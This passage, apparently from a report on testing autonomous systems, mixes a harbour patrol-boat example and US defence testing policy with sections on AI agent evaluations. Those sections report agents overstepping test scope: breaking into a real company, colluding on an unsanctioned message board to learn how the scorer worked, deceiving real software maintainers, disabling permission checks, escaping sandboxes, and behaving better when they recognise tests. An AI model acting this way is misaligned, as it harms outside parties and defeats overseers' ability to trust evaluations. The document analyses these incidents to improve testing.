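If testers cannot find every surprise, some will first appear in service. ISO 21448 therefore requires manufacturers to define a monitoring process before release. Reichenbächer and colleagues give the example of an on-board recorder that captures emergency reactions and occasions when a driver unexpectedly takes over. Manufacturers can also use monitoring to check whether they estimated the residual risk correctly.

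Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, propose that companies could release cars with less statistical confidence if they monitored them more strictly afterwards. The companies would also need a practicable amount of testing, rigorous engineering and a strong safety culture. This is reasonable for surprises that cause near misses before they cause deaths, because the company may be able to make changes in time, but the public bears the risk while the company learns.

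That risk may not be spread evenly. Koopman, Kane and Black, in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, warn that many cars can meet the same surprise at once, for instance during a wildfire or on Halloween, when pedestrians wear unfamiliar costumes. A company could then have several accidents before it had time to respond to the first. Exposure also grows with fleet size. At one surprise per million miles, a fleet that drives a million miles a day meets about one a day, and a fleet ten times as large meets about ten.

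The port authority has one boat, which makes ten transits a night. If it meets a rowing crew on one transit in ten thousand, it will meet one about every 2.7 years, and the first meeting could kill someone. Monitoring is therefore a poor way to discover that failure. Monitoring would work much better for a boat that circles anchored yachts, because the harbourmaster could see the recordings and order a change before anyone was hurt. The searchers can stop sooner where monitoring is likely to give a harmless warning, and should use the saved time to search situations where the first failure could be fatal.

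## Capability tests and conduct tests for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to plan a task and carries it out with tools such as email and a web browser. Suppose the port authority also wants an agent to assign berths to visiting ships. The authority needs to know whether the agent can do the job, and what else it might do with access to the harbour's email account.

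Testers of AI agents distinguish capability, which is what an agent can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has several options. A conduct test measures a propensity, such as how often an agent exceeds its permissions.

### Where the two distinctions part

Capability is similar to performance, and propensity is similar to what a behaviour search looks for, but neither pair matches exactly. A performance test of the berth agent would sample ordinary days and report how often the agent assigned berths correctly. Capability testers usually want to know the most an agent can achieve, so they may give it better tools or more attempts. An agent that succeeds at a task on 10% of attempts would do badly in a performance test, but if it can try 20 times, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰, if the attempts are independent).

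That matters most for dangerous capabilities, which testers have to search for because requirements don't list abilities such as breaking into a bank. An agent may show such a capability only with the right tools and instructions, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. A successful attempt isn't necessarily unintended behaviour, because the agent may only have done what the testers asked. The capability may even be a selling point. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that a model from the AI company Anthropic rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. This ability is useful to companies that want to repair their software, but it also gives Anthropic a reason to restrict who can use the model.

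Unintended behaviour includes mistakes as well as bad tendencies. The berth agent might misread a tide table and send a tanker to a berth that is too shallow, and a test of whether the agent respects its permissions won't reveal that problem.

### Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5

AI developers publish their test results in documents called system cards. The table summarises the main conclusions of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and the audit result from the company's announcement. Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want.

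| Area | Kind of test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Capability | Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known weapons, but not novel ones |
| AI research | Capability | It is far from able to replace the company's researchers |
| Hacking | Capability | It equals or beats two earlier models on every reported test, with no sign that it can develop novel attacks |
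| Harmful requests in conversation | Conduct | It is broadly comparable to Opus 5, but gives harmless answers to single requests slightly less often |
| Work as an agent | Both | It refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested |
| Alignment | Conduct | It has the best audit scores so far, and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low |

A model may refuse a task that it could do, so a capability test has to distinguish refusal from inability. For this reason, Anthropic used a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training to test how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign. That version did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model. For the refusal tests, the company left out the extra safeguards it applies in production, so the low refusal rate applies only to the model without those safeguards.

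Anthropic judges dangerous capabilities against thresholds. For AI research, it looked for evidence that AI had doubled the pace of AI development for a sustained period and found none. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days. Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own. METR says it did not try to assess the model's alignment.

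The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls such judgements "a function of vibes", although he thinks they mostly lead to good decisions. He wants Anthropic to say what biology score would have crossed its threshold. He also disputes Anthropic's conclusion about AI research for the newer Mythos 5.2, citing a METR estimate that AI was making research at the company about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. The estimate was for a different internal model, but it is so close to a doubling that the conclusion depends on how Anthropic treats the uncertainty. Anthropic could answer part of this criticism by publishing its scoring rules before the tests, as the harbour testers should before their trial.

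The main conduct test is an automated behavioural audit of roughly 2,000 scenarios (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model is much less likely than other recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed the limits it has been given. Anthropic has extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but acknowledges that the tests still have limitations.

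An audit can miss rare behaviours because it runs a limited number of scenarios. If a behaviour appears in none of 2,000 independent scenarios, its rate is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, by the 3/*n* bound. Agents that carry out a million tasks a day could still produce it up to about 1,500 times. The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the audit, and Anthropic chose its scenarios to reveal trouble rather than to match ordinary use.

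Developers can also look for misconduct in real work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes how the company monitored the model's internal use. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety controls or started other agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic judged that the model did this to finish the user's task. The company also raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which were tests of capability, had made it less certain.

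### Capability tests that caused harm

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

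In August 2026, METR reported on its investigation of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test's scorer worked, which makes the incident resemble specification gaming. The number of tasks an agent solves doesn't show whether it went outside the test to solve them, so a capability test needs a second oracle that checks for this.

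Because these agents could read each other's messages, the incident may be statistically closer to one observation than to 700. The figure of 700 therefore doesn't mean that an agent working alone would join such an attack 58% of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar experience two weeks later. Shivam (2026), in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, reports that the institute ran one hacking task 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. It gave the agents live internet access so they could find their own tools. It also switched off the classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure raw capability.

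In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the test. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived its maintainers, but a human reviewer rejected the code. The institute noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI disclosed two more escapes from its own tests on the day the institute published its findings.

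The counts in Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) give a rate of 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 36%. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that one agent left account details in public for agents in other runs to use, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The other six models acted outside the test in one of their 79 combined runs.

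Monitor's *Claude in GPT samostojno lagala, zavajala in manipulirala, da bi vdrla* points out that the agents had internet access from the start, so they did not escape onto it. Nobody had told them to leave other people's websites alone or not to manipulate anyone. Their behaviour was still unintended, because the institute rejected it and stopped the runs as soon as it found out. The 21% measures how often Mythos 5 went too far when its instructions left a gap, on a very hard task and without its usual filters. Its rate of breaking an explicit rule could be quite different.

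### Attempts and successes

The institute later studied this kind of conduct in a full simulation, where no outsider could be hurt. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was tested before its release, again with the classifiers off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

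It is tempting to conclude that the newer model is almost five times as inclined to exceed its instructions. However, the rate of completed attacks depends on both propensity and capability:

P(completes) = P(attempts) × P(completes, given an attempt).

Suppose both models attempted an attack in 35% of runs, a figure invented for illustration. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall success rate of 6.3% would then mean that 18% of its attempts succeeded, and GPT-6 Astra's 29.2% would mean that about 83% did. The newer model would attempt attacks no more often than the older one, but would succeed more often. Someone deciding whether to release the model should look at the overall rate of successful attacks, because that determines the harm. An engineer who wants to change the model's conduct needs to know how often it attempted an attack.

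Conduct can decide whether a company releases a model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On that account, OpenAI would have dropped the release however capable the model was. But without the model's failure rate, or the rate OpenAI would have accepted, outsiders can't tell how strict its standard was or whether it would apply the same one to the next model.

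### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Defence testers are now considering agents for command and control, where an agent might propose which unit to send where. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether established test methods would still work for such agents. They took 240 test practices from 26 mainly American, British and NATO documents and identified the assumptions behind each one about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and concluded that agents weaken all of them. The table illustrates each assumption with an invented case involving the berth agent.

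| What testers assume | How the berth agent could upset it |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample from each | Two berth swaps look alike, but one of them blocks the lifeboat |
| They can specify the inputs in advance | The agent looks up tides on a website that nobody chose |
| The connected systems are known before deployment and stay representative | A shipping line later connects its own booking agent |
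| Repeated runs are independent draws from a stable process | An odd choice early in one run changes everything after it |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Notes that the agent saved last month alter its choices today |
| The objective stays fixed | Told to reduce delays, the agent begins to turn small boats away |
| Parts behave in combination as they did alone | Two well-behaved agents keep cancelling each other's bookings |
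| A person can notice trouble and step in | A clerk approves 200 changes an hour without reading them |

Agents are hard to test largely because testers have to judge a long chain of actions instead of a single answer. If a task takes 100 steps and the agent has a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each, it will finish only about 37% of such tasks. How the agent completes a task also matters, since it could free a berth by sending a captain a false storm warning.

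According to Richard and colleagues, the problem lies in the argument that connects test results to a claim about the system in service. The results may be accurate and the claim clear, but the agent in service may have different tools, memories and neighbouring systems from the one tested. A programme could therefore complete every planned test and still have little reason to trust the agent.

They acknowledge that they inferred these weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing any agents. They also relied on public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. The incidents of July 2026 provide some of the missing evidence on two of the assumptions. Agents at OpenAI and in the British test passed information between runs that were supposed to be separate, so repeated runs were not independent. The agents with live internet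 access also encountered people and websites that no tester had selected.

Some of the assumptions were doubtful before AI agents existed. The US Army could not rely on Patriot's crews to step in, and test results can go out of date for any system that keeps learning in service.

Richard and colleagues think programmes can still use tests to support narrower claims about agents if the necessary methods mature. The port authority might be able to show that its berth agent assigns berths correctly on 99% of ordinary days, though it could not show that the agent is safe in general. The narrower claim would depend on three conditions: the agent uses only four named tools, its memory is erased every night, and a separate program blocks email to anyone outside an approved list. The authority would also set an expiry date for the evidence, and would then have to decide again whether to keep using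 the agent.

### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a patrol boat, a language model might behave better because it is being tested. Tangermann describes in *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble* how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of Anthropic's alignment tests in 2025 and then, in the company's words, "would generally behave unusually well".

A model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, so Anthropic looks for suspicion in the model's internal activity as well as in what it writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading this activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. The table compares the share of such transcripts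 with results from another conduct test, which Help Net Security reports. In that test, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Most of the roughly 1,800 scenarios could be solved only by escaping.

| Model | Audit transcripts in which test recognition affected a choice | Sandbox scenarios in which the model went outside |
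|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 recognised tests at almost the same rate, but Opus 5.5's escape rate was less than a sixth of Mythos 5.1's. This is evidence against the idea that newer models stay in the sandbox only because they know someone is watching. It isn't conclusive, because the recognition figures come from the audit, and the models may have found the sandbox test easier or harder to recognise. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is about four scenarios, which could easily be due to chance.

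cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often recognition occurs but gives little idea of how much it changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without that, nobody can correct the audit results. This invented audit of 2,000 scenarios shows how far off they could be. In 200 of them, the model has a strong temptation to break a rule, and it would do so half the time if it believed the situation was real. It recognises 180 of those 200 as tests and behaves perfectly in them. It breaks the rule in 10 of the remaining 20, so the testers report a rate of 0.5%. If the same situations occurred in real use and the model took them for real, the rate would be 100 in 2,000, or 5%.

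Suppose the model also recognises 680 of the other 1,800 scenarios, making 860 of 2,000 in total, or 43%. Counting only the scenarios that the model did not recognise would not correct the result. It gives 10 in 1,140, or 0.9%, which is still far too low because the model recognises the tempting scenarios most often. This could well happen if those scenarios look the most contrived. Testers should therefore report recognition separately for each kind of scenario. They could also run a more realistic and a less realistic version of each scenario and compare the model's behaviour.

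Believing it is in a test can also make an agent behave worse. iTnews reports that in the British test of July 2026, a Mythos 5 agent considered whether its surroundings were real and wrote that the public website it was using probably was. But it seems to have concluded that the software developers it was deceiving were part of the exercise. An agent that wrongly believes it is in a test may treat real people as part of it, so testers can't assume that agents always behave better in conduct tests than in real use.

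Monitoring real use avoids some of this difficulty, because most real tasks don't look like tests. But the monitors must be able to see what the model is doing. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing side tasks without detection, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This capability test result affects how much anyone should trust a clean conduct record.

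## Who carries out the search

The engineers who run the port authority's performance trial already know the patrol boat and the range, so using them for a behaviour search would cost the least. But they have spent a month hoping for clean transits, and whoever runs the search has to want to find problems. The authority could still give them the search, or it could use a separate team in the same programme or an outside body.

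### What testers overlook

Some testers miss unintended behaviour because they don't look for it. Software researchers call this positive test bias, the habit of choosing tests that check that a program works. Such a tester might check the boat's collision avoidance by sending a yacht across its path on a steady course in daylight. Myers traced the habit to people's goals. If he was right, a manager can reduce it by giving the same testers a different goal.

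A programme can check its own testers for the habit. Before each run that a tester chooses by hand, she writes down what she expects the boat to do. If she expected acceptable behaviour in 190 runs out of 200, she has mostly been checking that the boat works, even if the exercise was planned as a search. The manager can then ask for more runs in which she expects trouble, and see whether she finds more of the faults the builder planted.

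Giving testers a new goal won't help them test for things they don't know about. If the builder's engineers didn't think of two vessels joined by a rope when they wrote the tracking software, they probably won't think of it when they choose tests either. A retired tug master would ask about towlines right away.

A second team therefore helps most when its blind spots differ from the first team's. Suppose, for illustration, that each team alone misses half of the boat's failure regions. If half the regions are hard for both teams, so that each misses a hard one 90% of the time and an easy one 10% of the time, the share that both miss is

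(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 = 41%.

If the same regions are hard for both teams, adding the second team reduces the missed share by only 9 percentage points, from 50% to 41%. If the regions that are hard for one team are easy for the other, both teams miss 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, a reduction of 41 points for the same money. Two teams of radar engineers from the same company are probably closer to the first case.

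The hazard analysis of the XQ-58A found problems that earlier reviews had missed. The analysts brought a fresh view of the aircraft, but they also had a new method and extra time, so it is impossible to tell how much the change of people contributed.

### Three ways to staff a search

The table compares the three arrangements for the patrol boat.

| | Performance testers | Separate team in the programme | Outside body |
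|---|---|---|---|
| Access | They already have the boat, its code and its logs | It has much the same access if the manager agrees | It gets what a contract or the law provides |
| Knowledge | They know the design well and share many of its assumptions | It can learn the design and question it | It has to learn the design, but may have seen other boats fail |
| Incentives | They want the trial to finish on time | It wants findings, but may report to the manager who wants to deliver the boat | It has less to lose from bad news, unless it needs the builder's goodwill or another contract |
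| Cost | Lowest | Extra salaries and some nights on the range | Highest per useful night, because the builder also has to explain the boat |

Performance testers are a good choice for searches in the simulator, where they can follow up an odd result the same afternoon. They are a worse choice on the range, because when bad weather delays the trial, a manager who has to deliver 299 representative transits will be tempted to use the search nights to catch up. A separate team can object, but it will lose if the same manager decides.

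Outsiders don't depend on that manager for promotion, but they need time to learn how the boat works. If that takes four nights, they lose 40% of a ten-night search but only 13% of a thirty-night one. Short visits are therefore inefficient unless the builder can prepare the visitors beforehand with recordings and a simulator. An outside evaluator who worked at the builder's yard for months would lose a smaller share of the time, but might start to think like the builder's engineers.

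Outside testers do not always search for unintended behaviour. METR, for example, did not try to assess alignment when it tested Claude Opus 5.5. A reader told only that outsiders had tested the model could easily assume they had looked for misconduct. A developer that invites outside testers should publish what it asked them to look for, how long they had and what they could see.

Independence also does little good if nobody has to act on the findings. The US Army took Patriot to war in 2003 although operational tests had already shown that it misclassified aircraft. Testers with more independence might have found the same problem again. The programme needed someone with the authority to hold back the system until its developers had corrected the problem or someone had checked that the crews could cope with it.

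For the harbour, the authority could reasonably combine the arrangements. The builder's engineers would search in the simulator throughout. Two people who report to the harbourmaster, not the project manager, would have ten nights on the range reserved for them. They could abandon the plan when the boat did something odd, and could bring in a tug master and a rowing coach for a day or two each. These visitors would need no access to the code and would cost much less than a second team of engineers.

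### What the US rules require

The Pentagon mostly gives this job to its existing testers. Its main rules for operational testing of these systems are in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), usually called Manual 5000.101. Each programme's test team must include experts in AI or autonomy and must "document unexpected or emergent behavior". Operational testers, who come from a separate test organisation, must also document unexpected outcomes. They must evaluate how often the system performed unintended tasks. They must also evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, which Patriot's programme never tested.

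The manual defines functional testing as checking a system's expected behaviour for a given set of inputs or actions, and separates it from negative testing, which uses invalid or unexpected inputs. This distinction is close to the one between testing performance and searching for unintended behaviour, but a functional tester and a negative tester could both do their jobs properly and still miss the towline failure. A tug towing a barge is a valid input, and a common one in many harbours. The functional tester will try it only if somebody put tows on the list, and the negative tester may be sending the boat corrupted radar messages instead.

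Another rule comes closer to requiring a search. Test plans must account for conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits, and testers must identify and prioritise test cases for them. The manual also tells testers to use simulation to explore failure states safely, and lists fuzz testing and differential testing as possible methods. It doesn't specify how much of this a programme must do.

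The Department of Defense has firmer rules on access. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the developers' data, and must not show it to the developers, who could otherwise tune the system to it. The set must allow for erroneous inputs and include situations unlike those used in training, and it should grow over time. The programme manager must ensure that the testers can see the training data and technical details of the models. Test organisations also help to write contracts that give them access to the models and the developer's computing environment. A separate team needs this one-way access, which is much easier to obtain before the developer signs the contract.

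However, the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or to generative AI. The Department plans to extend it when test procedures for them mature. This leaves out the kind of training that produced the software agent on the XQ-58A, as well as the large language models inside AI agents. Excluding reinforcement learning is awkward because it is a common source of specification gaming.

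The autonomy guidebook that the Department of Defense issued in September 2025 lists 29 methods and practices, including STPA, adversarial testing, failure-path testing, and automated searches for outliers and performance boundaries. The list also includes practices such as open system architecture and task-based certification. The Department states that the guidebook "is not a directive" and doesn't set out organisational roles in it, so the guidebook can't require a programme to appoint searchers. The guidebook also excludes decision aids that take no physical action. A generative AI agent that only proposes which unit to send would therefore fall outside both the guidebook and the manual, although the Department's companion guidebook on AI-enabled systems may help its testers.

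Neither document gives the search for unintended behaviour its own staff, budget or report. The manual refers testers to other Department rules for reporting. A programme could probably meet the duty to document unexpected behaviour by listing the surprises that came up in ordinary trials, without searching for more.

The Pentagon sometimes sets out separate duties for one kind of testing. In February 2026 the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses) issued *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual of responsibilities and procedures for cyber testing. Cyber testers and behaviour searchers both look for things a system should not do, so a manual for behaviour searches would be reasonable. It would need to cover more than attacks, because a system can misbehave without being attacked, as the boat did when it stopped in the ferry lane.

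### Changes under way

The Pentagon had not revised Manual 5000.101 by July 2026, when the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed the original version. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, had recommended changes to the Pentagon's broader test policies. It wanted those policies to require testers to help shape a programme's acquisition strategy, testing to proceed in repeated rounds, and users to give their views throughout. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, agreed partly with five, and rejected one. Involving testers earlier would help searchers get access and range time written into the contract, but it would not by itself give anyone the job of searching.

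The policy on autonomous weapons is also due to change. Directive 3000.09 of January 2023 covers how the Pentagon develops and uses such weapons, and Manual 5000.101 requires test plans to comply with it where it applies. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes the directive's central rule, that designs must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Patriot launch that destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003 would be hard to reconcile with that rule, because the officer who ordered the launcher to ready did not intend it to fire.

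On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the 2023 text. He gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The 2023 text may therefore no longer apply, which is worth checking before planning tests around it. The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and for tests of security and reliability. An annual review could help, since the rules for testing AI go out of date quickly. But the memorandum also aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI, which may leave testers less time.

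*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that programmes talk to testers early and keep revising their performance measures with them. It also recommends placing operators with developers from the start and using contracts to make suppliers disclose which parts of a system contain AI, so that testers don't overlook "hidden AI". None of its main recommendations calls for a separate search team, but several would make one more effective. For instance, an operator who works beside the developers may notice that nobody has mentioned towlines.

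CNAS also recommends that developers and testers share common, validated simulation tools. This would save money and avoid arguments about whose simulator is right. But everyone would then miss the problems those tools fail to simulate, however independent the searchers are. Searchers should therefore have some money for a second simulator or for live trials of whatever the shared tools leave out.

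CNAS also points out that safety policies for test ranges assume a crew on board, and suggests adapting them because an uncrewed system puts different people at risk. A searcher could then run tests that would be too dangerous with a crew aboard, such as sending the patrol boat at a barge in a rising wind, though the tug's crew would still need protection.

### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

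Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which wrote Manual 5000.101, to oversee major programmes independently. It is the closest thing the Pentagon has to an outside reviewer of its own weapons. According to Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025), the law requires the office's leaders to approve test plans and report results for programmes above certain cost thresholds, such as $3 billion for procurement.

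In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's testing office. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office had 94 staff and was to keep 46, a reduction of 51%. GAO counts 126 authorised civilian posts, which were to fall to 30, a reduction of 76%. The percentages differ because some authorised posts were empty and Military Times' figures include military staff. The office also lost its contractor support within seven days. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), citing GAO's audit, reports that the office had 45 posts by September 2025.

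Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that the office had taken on redundant work that the law didn't require, and he put the savings at more than $300 million a year. A department looking for "non-statutory" functions to remove can easily remove behaviour searches from defence programmes if no law or manual requires them by name.

Unnamed sources gave Military Times another reason for the cuts. They said the office had just decided to oversee Golden Dome, the president's $175 billion missile-defence project, and officials worried that this would slow the project and raise its cost. One source said the office had heard that the project "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump". These are anonymous accounts of other people's motives, and the sources also described long-standing tension between the office and the armed services. Even so, the cuts show how limited the office's independence was,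 because the secretary could dismiss its staff even though programme managers could not.

The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for several years. The staff cuts don't explain the whole fall, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. But the list shrank by 35% and the staff by at least half, so the remaining staff had more programmes each. They told GAO that they often had to cover subjects outside their background, and they described gaps in expertise on electronic warfare. This makes it harder to search for unintended behaviour, which requires someone who knows a system well enough to suspect what it might do wrong.

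The office is even less likely to oversee programmes on the Pentagon's fast track. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110 efforts on the "middle tier" pathway, which skips some of the usual acquisition steps. Its staff warned that the armed services could use such pathways to avoid tests that the law requires. Hegseth has defended the greater emphasis on speed, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He has a point if troops would otherwise fight with older and worse equipment. But if an autonomous weapon reaches the field with behaviour that nobody found, some of the acquisition risk becomes operational risk.

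The effects on the weapons are still unknown. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". GAO also concluded that the cuts make troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify an example. A year is a short time for one to emerge, because many of the weapons that got less scrutiny in 2025 will not have seen much use, and a shortfall that no tester recorded may go unnoticed until an accident.

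Some of the damage could be to the office's records of past tests. Those searching for unintended behaviour need old test data because a new weapon may fail in the same way as an earlier one. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which supports the office under contract, manages its repository of test data. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raises the questions of whether the Pentagon needs its own repository, whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes, and whether the director has enough authority to decide how many staff the office needs.

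People outside the Pentagon have lost access to much of this history. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes how the office took its public reports off its website and put them behind a log-in that requires a Defense Department identity card. An official said the reason was that adversaries could use AI to build a profile of American weaknesses from the reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that publishing the annual reports, which the law requires, helps ensure that the Pentagon fixes critical deficiencies.

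The official's worry is reasonable, because a list of the situations in which a weapon misbehaves is useful to an enemy. But it is a better argument for withholding details of unrepaired failures than for withdrawing years of reports that anyone could already have copied. The Pentagon could publish the kinds of misbehaviour it found and whether it had fixed them, without describing how to cause them. Otherwise, engineers on civilian programmes who want to learn how autonomous weapons have misbehaved in tests will have to rely more on accident inquiries.

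## From finding to design change

On the fourth night of the search, the testers hire a tug towing a barge on an 80-metre line. The patrol boat steers for the gap between them, and its runtime monitor stops it just short of the towline. The builder now has to turn this finding into a change that makes the boat safer. The details of the harbour example are again invented.

### Finding the cause

The engineers first try to reproduce the failure by replaying the situation in the simulator and, if necessary, on the water. One clean repeat means little if the failure is intermittent. If the boat steers into the gap on 30% of attempts, three repeats will all be clean 34% of the time (0.7³), and the engineers need nine repeats for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again. After the fix, they will need at least as many clean runs to distinguish a working fix from luck.

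The engineers then look for the smallest set of conditions that triggers the failure. That night there was haze, rain, a strong tide, a ferry nearby, dim lights on the barge, an 80-metre line, a turning tug and a brief loss of the radio link. They return half of these conditions to normal and check whether the boat still fails. Programmers call the automated version of this method delta debugging.

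| Run | Unusual conditions kept | Does the boat enter the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dim lights, 80-metre line, turning tug, lost link | Yes |
| 2 | Turning tug, lost link | No |
| 3 | Dim lights, 80-metre line | Yes |
| 4 | 80-metre line | Yes |

The long line is enough to trigger the failure, although other conditions might also trigger it without the line. The engineers then vary the line's length. Below 60 metres, the boat treats the gap as too narrow and goes round. Between 60 and 110 metres, it hits the line. Above 110 metres, the line sags so deep that the boat passes over it unharmed, but the boat is still making the same mistake. Engineers who looked only for collisions would wrongly put the upper edge of the failure region at 110 metres.

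The boat's log lists the tug and barge as two unrelated vessels. To check whether this is the cause, the engineers change only that entry, so that the steering software receives one long obstacle. The boat now goes round it, so the fault is in the tracking software. If the boat had still entered the gap between the tug and barge, they would have had to look at the steering software too.

### Severity and exposure

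Under the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), engineers grade a hazard by how bad the outcome could be and how likely that outcome is. They then use a table to combine the two grades into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low.

A towline that snaps can kill someone on the tug's deck, so the severity is "catastrophic", the worst grade. The boat makes ten transits a night, or 36,500 in ten years, and meets a tow on 0.4% of them, or 146. If one meeting in 50 killed someone, there would be about three deaths. An outcome that will occur several times in a system's life counts as "probable", and an outcome that is both catastrophic and probable is a high risk.

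The rowing-crew failure is forty times rarer, but the boat would meet a crew three or four times in those ten years and probably kill someone each time, so the failure belongs at the same level. A 49-metre pass that harms nobody can't be rated above medium, however often it happens.

These grades depend on knowing the probabilities. According to the standard, the failure probability of a software function is hard to determine, so engineers assess software by severity and by how much control it has over the hazard. The more control the software has, the more rigorously they must design and test it.

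### Choosing a remedy

The standard ranks remedies, and engineers should move down the list only when the better ones are impractical or insufficient. It doesn't mention retraining or operational domains, so their places in this table are a matter of judgement.

| Order of precedence | Remedy for the towline | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove the hazard through the choice of design | Move the route so that the boat cannot enter the channel tows use | Nobody patrols the channel |
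| 2. Alter the design to reduce the risk | Retrain the tracking software to recognise tows | It may miss some tows, and other behaviour may change |
| 3. Add an engineered safety feature | Set a runtime limit that stops the boat before it passes between two vessels moving in step | The boat may stop for two ferries travelling together |
| 4. Add a warning device | Sound an alarm ashore when two vessels move in step | The operator may react too late |
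| 5. Rely on signs, procedures, training or protective equipment | Tell operators to keep the boat in when a tow is due | Somebody will forget |

A narrower operational domain belongs at the top only if something enforces it. If it appears only in the operators' manual, it is a procedure and belongs at the bottom. The boat could not enforce a rule against operating near tows, because it can't recognise them.

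Changing a requirement has no separate place in the order of remedies, because it doesn't alter the boat. A new rule to keep clear of anything a vessel is towing would require the builder to apply one of the remedies and give later testers something to check. Dropping the requirement to patrol the channel would make the first remedy possible.

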